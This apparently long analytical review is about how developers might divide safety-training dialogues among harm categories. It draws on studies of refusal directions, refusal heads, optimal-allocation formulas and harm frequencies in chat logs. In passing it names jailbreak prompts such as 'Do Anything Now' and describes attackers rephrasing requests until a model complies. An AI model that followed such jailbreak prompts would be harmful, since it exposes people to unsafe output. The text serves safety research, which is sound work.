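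Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. They calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Some sets were unrelated to harm, such as questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, though a few pairs were close to 0.

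Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The researchers built a test set in which the unmodified Gemma refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. With any one direction added at the strength they report, it refused at least 92% of each. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, directions from incomplete questions produced short statements of confusion, while those from SORRY-Bench prompts produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they found that all the sets shared a small core of features, but many more were specific to one or a few sets.

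Removing directions gave more varied results. Removing any single direction from Gemma left more than 85% of its refusals of harmful prompts in place, while in Qwen-7B the share ranged from about a quarter to nearly all. Different refusals therefore have much in common, but a single direction doesn't always control all of them.

The similar effects of adding different directions are weaker evidence for transfer than they seem, because a model that refuses nearly every harmless prompt along with the harmful ones isn't responding to their content. The experiment shows that many directions can cause a refusal, but a safety dialogue also has to teach the model when to refuse.

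Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied how models represent harm, as distinct from refusal. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in intent, such as a request for a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and the same request for tomatoes. They calculated a harm direction for each of 11 categories, using 100 pairs per category. They also calculated a general harm direction from pairs drawn from all the categories, and subtracted the part of each category's direction that pointed the same way, which left the part specific to that category.

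They then added this remainder to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm. In all three models, the effect was largest for hate and adult content. It was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy, and weak or absent for the other categories, including malware, fraud and financial advice. The order of the categories was similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

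Malware and fraud had weak signals of their own after Park and colleagues removed the general signal. This could mean that these categories need more examples, or that they rely almost entirely on the general signal. If they do rely on it, they would benefit most from examples of other harms, while hate and adult content would gain more from their own. The experiment doesn't settle which reading is right. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so the study doesn't cover harms that the model fails to refuse.

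Larger increases in judgments of harm also did not always come with more refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the hate remainder raised judgments of harm by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless instructions. Adding the remainder for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5 points but made the model refuse 7% of harmless instructions.

The ability to produce harmful answers is also partly shared between harm types. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that it depends partly on a small set of a model's parameters, and that the sets for different harm types overlap considerably. Disabling the parameters associated with one type also reduced harmful answers about others, with little effect on most general abilities. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain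 their risks, so this recognition is at least partly separate from the ability to produce harmful answers.

Orgad and colleagues also found that the parameters behind harmful answers were easier to separate from those behind ordinary abilities in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions. In one family of models, this separation emerged gradually over successive stages of training. Safety training may therefore help create the separation that researchers find in finished models. If the training covered many harms, a shared mechanism in the finished model doesn't show that training on a few would have produced it. Such a mechanism is an even weaker guide to the effect of dialogues mixed into early pretraining, when the model may not yet have one.

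### Recognising a harm and refusing it

To refuse an unfamiliar kind of request because it is harmful, a model has to recognise the harm and then decline. Training on fraud can strengthen the habit of declining without teaching the model to recognise a dangerous chemistry question. The model would then refuse weapons requests only when they look dangerous, even if its refusals in different categories have much in common internally.

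*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeSwitch, a system with separate components for detection and refusal. A detector reads the model's activations and predicts whether it is about to give an unsafe answer. If it predicts one, the system switches on a refusal head, a trained addition to the last layer that makes the model more likely to decline and explain why.

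The researchers also tried leaving the refusal head on all the time. Llama-3.1-8B then gave unsafe answers to 2% of SORRY-Bench requests, but it answered only 37% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 74% without the head. When the detector decided when to switch the head on, the model gave unsafe answers to 7% of SORRY-Bench requests and answered 63% of the harmless ones. The head was equally capable of refusing in both setups, so the difference came from how well the system could tell which requests to refuse.

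The detector was least accurate for environmental crimes, financial advice and religious promotion, and it generally did worse in categories where the original model complied more often. Han and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may contain little about the topics the detector handled worst, but they didn't test this. The detector also missed some harmful requests hidden among safe ones, so the form of a request can matter as well as its category.

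Han and colleagues then trained refusal heads on requests from SORRY-Bench, from TrustLLM (another collection of safety tests) or from both. These are the rates of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data for the refusal head | Tested on SORRY-Bench | Tested on TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal head | 58.1% | 19.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| TrustLLM | 29.6% | 9.9% |
| Both | 6.6% | 7.6% |

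The head trained on SORRY-Bench did slightly better on TrustLLM's requests than the head trained on TrustLLM. The head trained on TrustLLM, however, only halved the rate on SORRY-Bench. Han and colleagues think this is probably because SORRY-Bench covers a wider variety of harmful requests.

Breadth is a plausible explanation, but the two collections also differ in other ways, including the wording and difficulty of their requests. The one-point difference on TrustLLM is small, and training on both collections probably added examples as well as categories. To isolate breadth, a developer could train two models on equal numbers of dialogues from the same pool, one with ten categories and the other with 40. Han and colleagues also describe restricting the data only for the refusal head. If the detector was trained on both collections, the experiment tested whether refusal carries over to new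 requests but showed little about recognising new harms.

### Categories likely to need their own examples

Transfer seems least likely to be enough for harms that take specialist knowledge to recognise. A model trained to refuse harassment may well refuse an explicit request for help making a chemical weapon, but a question about a single technical step may look like ordinary chemistry to anyone but an expert. Del Pinal and colleagues found substantial transfer from harassment to chemical and biological requests, which counts against the idea that specialist categories always need a large supply of their own dialogues. None of these studies tests whether that transfer extends to requests that don't mention the harm. A developer could test this by leaving the weapons dialogues out of training and evaluating the model on explicit and technical requests separately.

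Categories where developers choose different policies probably need their own examples too. One company may let its model write campaign advertisements while another forbids it, and training on fraud dialogues can't show a model which policy applies. The same is true of some medical, legal and financial advice and of sexual content for adults. Kasliwal and colleagues' results for health and legal requests are consistent with this, as are the high failure rates Kumar and colleagues found for political campaigning and professional advice, but neither study establishes the cause.

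More refusals may not be the right remedy for contested categories. In the Gemma experiment, the health edit raised refusals of health requests no more than edits for other harms did, although the test was very small. The model may instead need training on where permitted requests end. Contrast examples could provide this by showing, for instance, a helpful answer to a request for general information about a drug and a refusal to set a dose for a particular patient. Without such examples, over-refusal can spread to new categories along with the refusals a developer wants, as it did in Kim and Kim's keyword experiment.

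## Calculating the best split of a fixed budget

A developer could calculate the best allocation if they knew how often people make each kind of harmful request, how bad each harm is and how fast refusals improve with more examples. Nobody has all of these numbers for a real model. Doing the calculation with invented numbers is still useful because it shows how far each simple rule can be from the best allocation and which numbers a developer should measure first.

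### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average damage per harmful request. Let pᵢ be the share of harmful requests that fall in category i, sᵢ the severity of one unsafe answer, and fᵢ the harmful response rate. Then

H = Σ pᵢ sᵢ fᵢ

The rate fᵢ depends on nᵢ, the number of safety dialogues in the category. Researchers often describe learning curves with a power law, which here would be

fᵢ = aᵢ nᵢ^(−α)

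The constant aᵢ measures how hard the category is, and α measures how quickly the rate falls. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of dialogues halves the rate. If α is 0.05, it reduces the rate by only 7%.

The developer wants to minimise H while the nᵢ add up to the budget N. Write wᵢ for the product pᵢsᵢaᵢ, the category's weight. The best split then follows in four steps:

1. One more dialogue in category i lowers H by about α wᵢ nᵢ^(−α−1), the slope of that category's term.
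2. At the best split, this gain is the same in every category. If it weren't, moving a dialogue from a category with a small gain to one with a larger gain would lower H.
3. Setting the gain equal to a common value λ and solving for nᵢ gives nᵢ = (α wᵢ / λ)^(1/(1+α)).
4. Since α and λ are the same for every category, nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(1/(1+α)).

Scaling the counts so that they add up to N gives

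nᵢ = N × wᵢ^(1/(1+α)) / Σⱼ wⱼ^(1/(1+α))

The exponent 1/(1+α) shrinks the differences between weights. The table shows the resulting split between two categories when one has 100 times the weight of the other.

| α | Ratio of dialogues at the best split |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 22 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 1 |

When α is small, the best split is roughly proportional to each category's weight, which is its frequency times its severity times its difficulty. Prevalence weighting and severity weighting each use only one of these three factors. When α is large, the best split is close to even, because the rate in the heavier category soon gets so low that further dialogues there achieve little.

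If α differs between categories, the first two steps still hold, but the developer has to solve for the counts numerically, and the best shares change with the size of the budget. Li, Liu and Xing (2025) found in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that the best mixture of general instructions, maths and code was different for budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens.

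Jerzy Neyman solved a similar problem for surveys in 1934. He showed that, for a fixed number of interviews, the estimated average is most precise when each part of the population gets interviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its answers. This is the formula above with α = 1 and each weight equal to the square of that product.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 dialogues to divide among three harms. The common one makes up 90% of harmful requests and has a severity of 1, the occasional one makes up 9.9% and has a severity of 10, and the rare one makes up 0.1% and has a severity of 1,000. All three have a = 1 and α = 0.5, so the harmful response rate for each harm is one divided by the square root of its number of dialogues.

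| Allocation | Common | Occasional | Rare | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence weighting | 900 | 99 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Severity weighting | 1 | 10 | 989 | 1.24 |
| Uniform | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.158 |
| Best split | 319 | 339 | 342 | 0.158 |

Prevalence weighting and severity weighting both lead to more than seven times as much expected harm as the best split. Under prevalence weighting, nearly all of the expected harm comes from the rare harm, which has only one dialogue. Under severity weighting, most of it comes from the common harm, which then has only one dialogue.

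Uniform allocation does so well only because the severities in the example almost cancel the frequencies, leaving weights of 0.9, 0.99 and 1. If the severity of the rare harm is 10 instead of 1,000, its weight drops to 0.01 and the best split becomes 473, 504 and 23 examples. Expected harm is then 0.088, compared with 0.104 for uniform allocation, 0.139 for prevalence weighting and 0.176 for severity weighting.

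In this second version, the best split saves 16% compared with an even one. The saving depends on α. With α = 0.05 it would be only about 2%, so a developer whose refusals improve that slowly would gain little from dividing the budget carefully.

The power law breaks down when a category has very few dialogues. With a = 3 and α = 0.5, it gives a failure rate above 1 for fewer than nine dialogues, and an infinite rate for none. The developer has to cap the rate at 1, or at the rate measured before training if that is lower. *How much data do you need?* (2024), a paper on how many training examples a classifier needs per class, places the power law in the middle of a learning curve. Where the capped curve is flat, the first few dialogues achieve nothing, so the equal-gain rule can fail. In that case, the developer also has to check whether leaving a category out would do less harm than giving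 it a few dialogues. The cap doesn't change the figures above, because in them a single dialogue gives a rate of exactly 1.

### Minimising the worst category's failure rate

In the second version of the example, the best split leaves the rare harm with a harmful response rate of 21%, while the rates for the other two are below 5%. Some developers would find that unacceptable, however low the expected harm. They could instead choose the split that minimises the highest rate in any category.

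At the best split for this objective, all the rates are equal. If one category had a higher rate than the rest, moving dialogues to it would bring the maximum down. So aᵢ nᵢ^(−α) = r for every category, where r is the shared rate. Solving for nᵢ gives (aᵢ/r)^(1/α), and scaling to the budget gives

nᵢ = N × aᵢ^(1/α) / Σⱼ aⱼ^(1/α)

The best split no longer depends on frequency or severity. If all categories are equally hard, it is an even split, so there is a reason to divide examples evenly beyond convenience.

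If the categories aren't equally hard, this objective gives the harder ones a much larger share than minimising expected harm does. Suppose α is 0.5 and the third category is twice as hard as the other two (a = 2). It gets about 667 of 1,000 dialogues, the others get about 167 each, and all three have a rate of 7.7%. If frequency times severity is the same for all three, minimising expected harm would give the hard category only 442. With α = 0.05, the exponent 1/α is 20, so a category twice as hard as another would get about a million times as many dialogues.

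This is a serious drawback, because some categories are hard for reasons that more examples can't fix. Kumar and colleagues found the highest failure rate in the "other" category, where many requests seem not to have been clearly harmful. A developer who followed the worst-category rule would put most of the budget there.

Group distributionally robust optimisation pursues the same objective by changing the training method. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, so that its examples counted for more. With standard settings on a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy stayed at 41%, because the network had already fitted every training example perfectly. When they stopped training early, that accuracy was 25% without the method and 88%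 with it.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to language models that solve maths problems. They group the problems by how often the model solves them and give more weight to the harder groups. In a separate experiment, they divide a fixed number of attempts among the groups using a square-root rule similar to Neyman's. Each change raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by about 10% relative to standard training. Nobody appears to have tried either change on refusals by harm category.

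### The choice of objective is a value judgement

In the second version of the example, moving from the best split to an even one cuts the failure rate for the rare harm from 21% to 5.5% but raises expected harm by 19%. No experiment can show whether that trade is worth making. A developer who wants to prevent as much damage as possible should accept the 21% failure rate, while one who thinks that people exposed to each kind of harm are owed some minimum protection should reject it.

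Intermediate positions can still produce extreme splits. For example, a developer could minimise the highest value of severity times failure rate across the harm categories. In the first version of the example, this would put more than 999 of the 1,000 dialogues into the rare harm.

Many developers choose these weights without noticing, when they pick a test set. If a share tᵢ of the test requests falls in category i, the overall harmful response rate on the test is Σ tᵢfᵢ, which is the formula for expected harm with tᵢ in place of pᵢsᵢ. A developer who keeps the model with the lowest overall rate is therefore minimising expected harm with the test's composition as the weights.

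A test with equal numbers of requests from the three categories gives the categories equal weight. In the example, common requests are 900 times as frequent as rare ones, so under equal weighting one unsafe answer about the rare harm in real use counts as much as 900 about the common harm. A test sampled from real traffic counts all unsafe answers as equally bad. Either weighting may be defensible, but few developers would choose a ratio of 900 to 1 if asked directly.

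Li and colleagues state that they give every domain equal weight because they want a general-purpose model, and they add a multiplier for developers who want to favour some domains. In one test of this, they cared only about medical questions. Their method produced a mix of 32% medical data and 68% general instructions, and the resulting model answered 76.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.4% after training on medical data alone. The difference is too small to count for much, but the result suggests that a training set can have very different proportions from the test without lowering accuracy.

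*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) contains a similar result for pretraining. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model and four kinds of text, the mixture predicted to be best differed from the target mixture except when the target was a single kind of text. So a developer who agrees with the weights in a test set still shouldn't simply copy its proportions into the training set.

### Adding transfer

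So far, each category's failure rate has depended only on its own dialogues. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a law that also includes the size of the whole training set. In the notation used here, it is

fᵢ = aᵢ nᵢ^(−α) + bᵢ N^(−β) + cᵢ

The first term falls as the group gets more examples of its own. The second falls as the total number of examples grows, whichever groups they come from. The third is error that more data can't remove.

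When the budget is fixed, the second and third terms are the same for every split, so the best split is the one already derived. Rolf and colleagues prove this for the case where α is the same in every group. They weight groups by frequency alone, but each group's frequency can be multiplied by its severity.

Their proof also shows that if groups are equally hard, any group rarer than average should get a larger share of the training set than its share of the population, even if the developer cares only about the average error. For example, if four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population and α = 1, their best shares of the training set are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%. Prevalence weighting therefore isn't the best rule even when all harms are equally severe.

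Transfer makes a poor split matter less. Suppose half of each failure rate in the second version of the example depended on the category's own dialogues and half on the total, with each half inversely proportional to the square root of the relevant number of dialogues. The best split would still be 473, 504 and 23, but its saving over uniform allocation would fall from 16% to 10%.

The law treats all outside examples as equally useful, whereas a transfer table can have a different value for each pair of categories. Rolf and colleagues found a case where outside examples made a model worse. They trained the model to recognise skin cancer in images from several research projects. One project contributed 7,401 benign images and no malignant ones, out of 16,965 images in total. Leaving that project's images out of training made the model better at telling malignant from benign in the other projects'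 images (0.905 compared with 0.890, where 1 is perfect).

Li and colleagues instead model transfer by counting examples from other domains as a smaller number of examples from the domain itself. This can change the best split greatly. Suppose ten dialogues from other categories are worth one from the category itself. In the second version of the example, the rest of the budget then gives the rare harm the equivalent of 100 dialogues, which is more than the best split would give it without transfer. The best split therefore includes no dialogues about the rare harm, and its failure rate is 10%.

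A developer therefore needs to know which kind of transfer applies, and this may vary by category. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, changing one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For some groups, the classifiers were equally accurate whether the group made up all of the training set or none of it. For others, accuracy was almost 10% lower when the training set contained no examples of them. The effect was larger when the model represented the two groups differently before fine-tuning.

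Groups that started with poor results didn't reliably benefit from more of their own data either, which is another problem for the worst-category rule because it depends on that benefit. If the same is true of refusals, a developer might find the categories that need their own dialogues by comparing the model's internal representations of different harms. But these experiments used classifiers with two possible answers, and refusing a request is more complicated.

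### Why floors make sense

When the calculation of the best split accounts for the developer's uncertainty about a, it produces a floor, which is a minimum number of dialogues for every category.

In the first version of the example, the rare harm has a severity of 1,000. If the model rarely fails in early tests of that category, the developer might estimate the category's a at 0.01 instead of 1. Its weight would then fall to 0.01, and the best split would again be 473, 504 and 23. If the estimate is right, the model will give unsafe answers to 0.2% of the rare requests. If a is really 1, the rate will be 21%, and a test with ten requests would still show no failures about one time in ten.

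Now suppose the developer puts the chance that a is really 1 at 10%. Expected harm rises in direct proportion to a, so the right weight is the average over both possibilities:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

With that weight, the best number of dialogues for the rare harm is 106, more than four times the number calculated without allowing for a small chance of a large error.

A floor of 100 examples achieves nearly the same result without needing any probabilities. The floor raises expected harm by about 3% if the low estimate is right, but lowers it from 0.294 to 0.189 if the estimate is wrong.

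Errors in α can be even more damaging, because the developer uses it to extrapolate from a small trial to the full budget. Rolf and colleagues tested this with book reviews from two genres. They fitted their law to 2,500 reviews from each genre, calculated the split that would minimise the larger of the two errors, and repeated this with ten different samples. For a new training set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002%, which is less than one review, to 82%.

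Small exponents are probably part of the reason. In a separate fit to the same reviews, α was 0.074 for one genre and 0.020 for the other, and the worst-category formula raises a to the power 1/α. A floor would have prevented the most extreme of these splits. Researchers already add floors by hand when a formula gives an implausible result. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, for example, the fitted law gave Wikipedia no weight for one target, so the researchers set it to 1%.

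Rolf's group also trained image classifiers on every mixture of two groups, which gives some idea of how much a minimum share helps. For a classifier sorting pictures of animals and vehicles, the average error rose sharply if animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and changed little between those limits. If refusals follow the same pattern, avoiding very small shares matters much more than finding the exact optimum.

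Floors use up the budget quickly when there are many categories. With 44 categories and 1,000 dialogues, a floor of 20 per category leaves only 120 dialogues to divide by weight, so the split is almost uniform.

### Missing numbers and moving targets

Nobody appears to have published a value of α for refusals in separate harm categories. Values from other tasks vary widely. Li and colleagues found values from 0.043 to 0.051 for instructions, maths and code. Rolf and colleagues studied five datasets and found exponents from 0.018 to 0.54 for a group's own examples.

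*DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) reports exponents from 0.085 to 0.548 for five kinds of fine-tuning data, but the curves fitted poorly, explaining between 18% and 64% of the variation. The curves also show how loss fell during a single training run, rather than how it differs between models trained on different amounts of data. Safety was one of the eight kinds of data in the run, but the paper gives no exponent for it.

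If α for refusals lies anywhere between 0.018 and 0.54, a category with 100 times the weight of another should get between 20 and 92 times as many dialogues. That would rule out anything close to an even split when the weights are so different. But most of these exponents describe a model's loss, which for a language model measures how well it predicts the text of the answers, and the rate of harmful responses could follow a different curve. When Li and colleagues reweighted Orca, a large instruction collection, lower loss didn't go with better performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

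Severity has no agreed scale, and the formula is sensitive to how it is rated. With α = 0.5, if one developer rates a harm ten times as severe as a colleague does, the developer's split would give it 4.6 times as many dialogues, relative to each other category, as the colleague's would. The formula also doesn't account for over-refusal. A split that minimises expected harm could still be bad if it concentrates refusals in a category where most requests that resemble harmful ones are harmless.

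The most fundamental problem is that expected harm is calculated with fixed frequencies, while attackers respond to the model's weaknesses. Someone who wants help with a weapon can rephrase the request until the model complies. If the model gives unsafe answers to 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the rate is 1%, the chance is still 39%. Attackers who don't mind which harm they cause can also look for the category where the model is weakest and send all their requests there.

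For requests like these, past traffic predicts future frequency poorly, and the worst-category objective better reflects the real risk. A developer might therefore use measured frequencies for harms that mostly involve ordinary users, such as harassment or bad medical advice, and set a maximum failure rate for the few severe harms that determined attackers are likely to pursue.

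## Matching the frequency of real requests

Prevalence weighting needs an estimate of pᵢ, the share of harmful requests that fall in each category. A developer with its own conversation logs can make one in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations.
2. Run a classifier that labels the harmful requests in the sample.
3. Map the classifier's labels to the harm categories in the training set.
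4. Correct the counts for the classifier's errors.

A category's frequency depends on whether the developer counts messages or people. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published about a million chatbot conversations in *WILDCHAT* and counted the best-known jailbreak prompts in them, which are meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Narotica, which demands explicit sexual stories, appeared 3,903 times, and Do Anything Now appeared 2,337 times. But only 211 users sent Narotica, while 531 sent Do Anything Now, so the order reverses if each user counts once. For a 2026 analysis of personal guidance, Anthropic sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users.

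A classifier that reads one message at a time also misses some harms more than others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but worrying after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation. Message-level labels therefore probably undercount self-harm more than hate speech, which is usually visible in the message itself.

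Counting the model's refusals would take fewer resources than running a classifier, but it would miss every harmful request that the model answered. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, typically for safety reasons. If developers set each category's share of examples from such counts, the categories in which the model refuses least reliably would look rarer than they are.

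When a developer maps a classifier's labels to harm categories, harms without a matching label can go uncounted. In 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool, which most studies of public logs rely on, had five main labels: sexual, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. A request for a phishing email fits none of them, so a developer using the tool would estimate fraud's share at close to zero. Llama Guard 3 has labels for non-violent crimes and privacy but none for harassment.

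### Correcting for false alarms

Suppose a developer samples 1,000,000 conversations, of which 200 (0.02%) contain a harmful request about weapons. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations.

| | Weapons request | No weapons request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,800 | 998,820 |

About 85% of the flagged conversations are false alarms, and the flagged share, 0.118%, is almost six times the true rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

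If the errors are known, the developer can correct for them. Let v be the true rate, d the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and e its false-alarm rate. The flagged share is then q = dv + e(1 − v), which gives

v = (q − e) / (d − e)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.118% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.02%. Because q and e are nearly equal, a small error in e causes a large error in the corrected rate. If the developer tests the classifier on 10,000 harmless conversations and finds ten false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for e runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The low end gives a corrected rate of 0.08%, which is four times too high, and the high end gives a negative rate.

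Having people read a sample of the flagged conversations works better. Of 400 chosen at random, about 61, or 15%, would be real weapons requests. Multiplying the flagged share by 15% and dividing by d, the share of real requests that get flagged, gives 0.02% again, now with an interval of roughly 0.015% to 0.025%. The developer still has to know d, which is hard to estimate because reviewers would have to read about 50,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed request.

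Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, made a correction of this kind on real data. They searched 777,453 English conversations for hostility and manipulation aimed at the model. A list of word patterns and the moderation tool's harassment and hate labels together flagged 3.00% of user messages. After a language model judged samples of the flagged messages, the estimate fell to 0.90%. Only one of the 76 sampled messages that matched the patterns for identity-based hate was genuine.

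The researchers' correction removes false alarms but doesn't add missed cases. When they checked 29 messages that neither method had flagged, they found four that met their broader definition of mistreatment. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but if the same share held across the whole log, the missed cases would far outnumber the ones found.

Suppose the developer's million conversations also contain 19,800 harmful requests of other kinds, all counted correctly. Matching the true frequency would give weapons 10 of 1,000 safety dialogues, but using the uncorrected count would give it 56. The extra dialogues might help, since a rare and severe harm probably deserves more than 10. But if the developer simply attaches refusals to the flagged conversations, about 47 of the 56 will teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

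### What public logs contain

Zhao and colleagues collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, to anyone who agreed to publication. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages, and 88.51% of those were sexual. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12%, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. The researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so each tool must have missed many.

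*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 on a website where visitors try out and compare models. A moderation tool flagged 54,427 of them, 62% for sexual content, 39% for harassment and under 2% for self-harm, with some conversations counted in more than one category.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, in which OpenAI tested its models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, provides a third set of shares. The table shows how prevalence weighting would divide 1,000 safety dialogues if a developer used each source's shares unchanged. An item that falls under several categories counts once in each.

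| Harm category | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ChatGPT test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 779 | 492 | 94 |
| Harassment | 92 | 306 | 137, together with hate |
| Hate | 18 | 52 | (counted above) |
| Violence | 104 | 137 | no such heading |
| Self-harm | 7 | 12 | no such heading |
| Illicit activity | no such heading | no such heading | 671 |
| Sensitive information | no such heading | no such heading | 98 |

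The WildChat column uses the category rates in the paper's appendix, which put sexual content at 5.93% of messages. That would be 98% of everything the tool flagged, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 88.51% figure.

Sexual content accounts for 779 dialogues in one column and 94 in another, but we can't infer much from this about how the users of these services differ. The moderation tool had no category for illicit activity, so in the public logs it missed any request about theft or hacking unless it flagged the conversation for something else.

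The ChatGPT prompts don't measure traffic either. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes them as an anonymised sample of production data that focuses on safety-related prompts, but doesn't explain how OpenAI selected them or whether the category shares match real use. The set includes harmless prompts and ambiguous ones, such as questions about recovering access to an account. Most of the ambiguous prompts fall under illicit activity, and OpenAI may have oversampled them because testing them was a main purpose of the paper. The illicit category also ranges from shoplifting to biological weapons, so a developer would still have to divide its 671 dialogues into narrower categories.

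The choice of tool also explains some of the concentration in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found among harmful LMSYS prompts. The paper required both of its automatic checks, OpenAI's tool and Llama Guard 3, to flag a prompt, which would have excluded most requests about fraud or malware from the count. Hate accounts for only 7% of the flagged conversations under OpenAI's labels but is one of the three largest categories under Llama Guard's. Llama Guard has no harassment label, so it may have put many harassing prompts under hate.

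Repetition also inflates some categories. Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of the messages their methods flagged were exact copies of earlier flagged ones. Among the messages that only the harassment and hate labels caught, the most common type followed a template that asks the model to say something toxic as a member of a named group. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the repeated prompts in the log. A developer who counted every copy would be measuring how often a few testers repeat their prompts.

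*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial services using 142,808 conversations that users had shared through public links. OpenAI's tool flagged 1.3% of user messages on the search service Perplexity, 2.7% on Claude, 2.8% on ChatGPT, 3.8% on Gemini and 4.0% on Grok. Detoxify instead put Claude highest, at 5.6%, though the Claude sample had only 946 conversations. People are unlikely to publish their most harmful requests, so all these rates are probably too low. Still, the threefold difference between services suggests that a developer shouldn't use another company's frequencies.

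### Figures from developers' own traffic

Developers can see far more traffic than any public log contains but publish little about it. The most useful figures for self-harm come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of three mental health risks.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
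| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The split among these risks also depends on whether a developer counts users or messages. Dividing 1,000 dialogues by users would give suicide and emotional attachment 405 each, while dividing them by messages would give suicide 556 and attachment 333. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent for users but included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts for messages. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods and users change.

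These percentages also measure something different from pᵢ, because many people who mention suicidal thoughts aren't asking for anything harmful, and the right answer is usually support rather than refusal. To compare self-harm with fraud or weapons, a developer would need the share of conversations that call for a safety dialogue in each category, which OpenAI's figures don't include.

Anthropic has published rates for another kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and were more common in personal areas such as relationships. Anthropic puts the rate at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject.

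According to The Decoder, the severe form of distorted beliefs occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, while milder forms of disempowerment occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. A developer who divides examples by frequency could therefore give this harm about 20 times as many dialogues by counting mild cases instead of severe ones. Choosing which cases to count is partly a judgement about severity, so a rule based on frequency still depends on severity.

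### The case for following traffic

Prevalence weighting is attractive because it reduces failures in the categories where most of them occur. In the four-category example with invented frequencies, harassment and fraud make up 85% of harmful requests. Reducing their failure rate from 4% to 2% would prevent 17 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests, while reducing the rate for weapons from 40% to zero would prevent four. The split that minimises unsafe answers is close to prevalence weighting if all harms are equally severe and equally hard to learn, and if refusals improve slowly with more examples.

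Traffic also shows how people phrase harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that only 53% of the messages in their log were in English, that users often switched languages or topics during a conversation, and that many jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online. A developer who writes tidy one-sentence requests in English will miss much of this. Wording can matter a great deal. Bianchi and colleagues showed that models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions.

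Logs also show which harmless requests resemble harmful ones in practice. A developer can turn these into contrast examples and check whether the model over-refuses them. Synthetic look-alikes, such as questions about blowing up balloons, are useful for testing but may be rare in real conversations.

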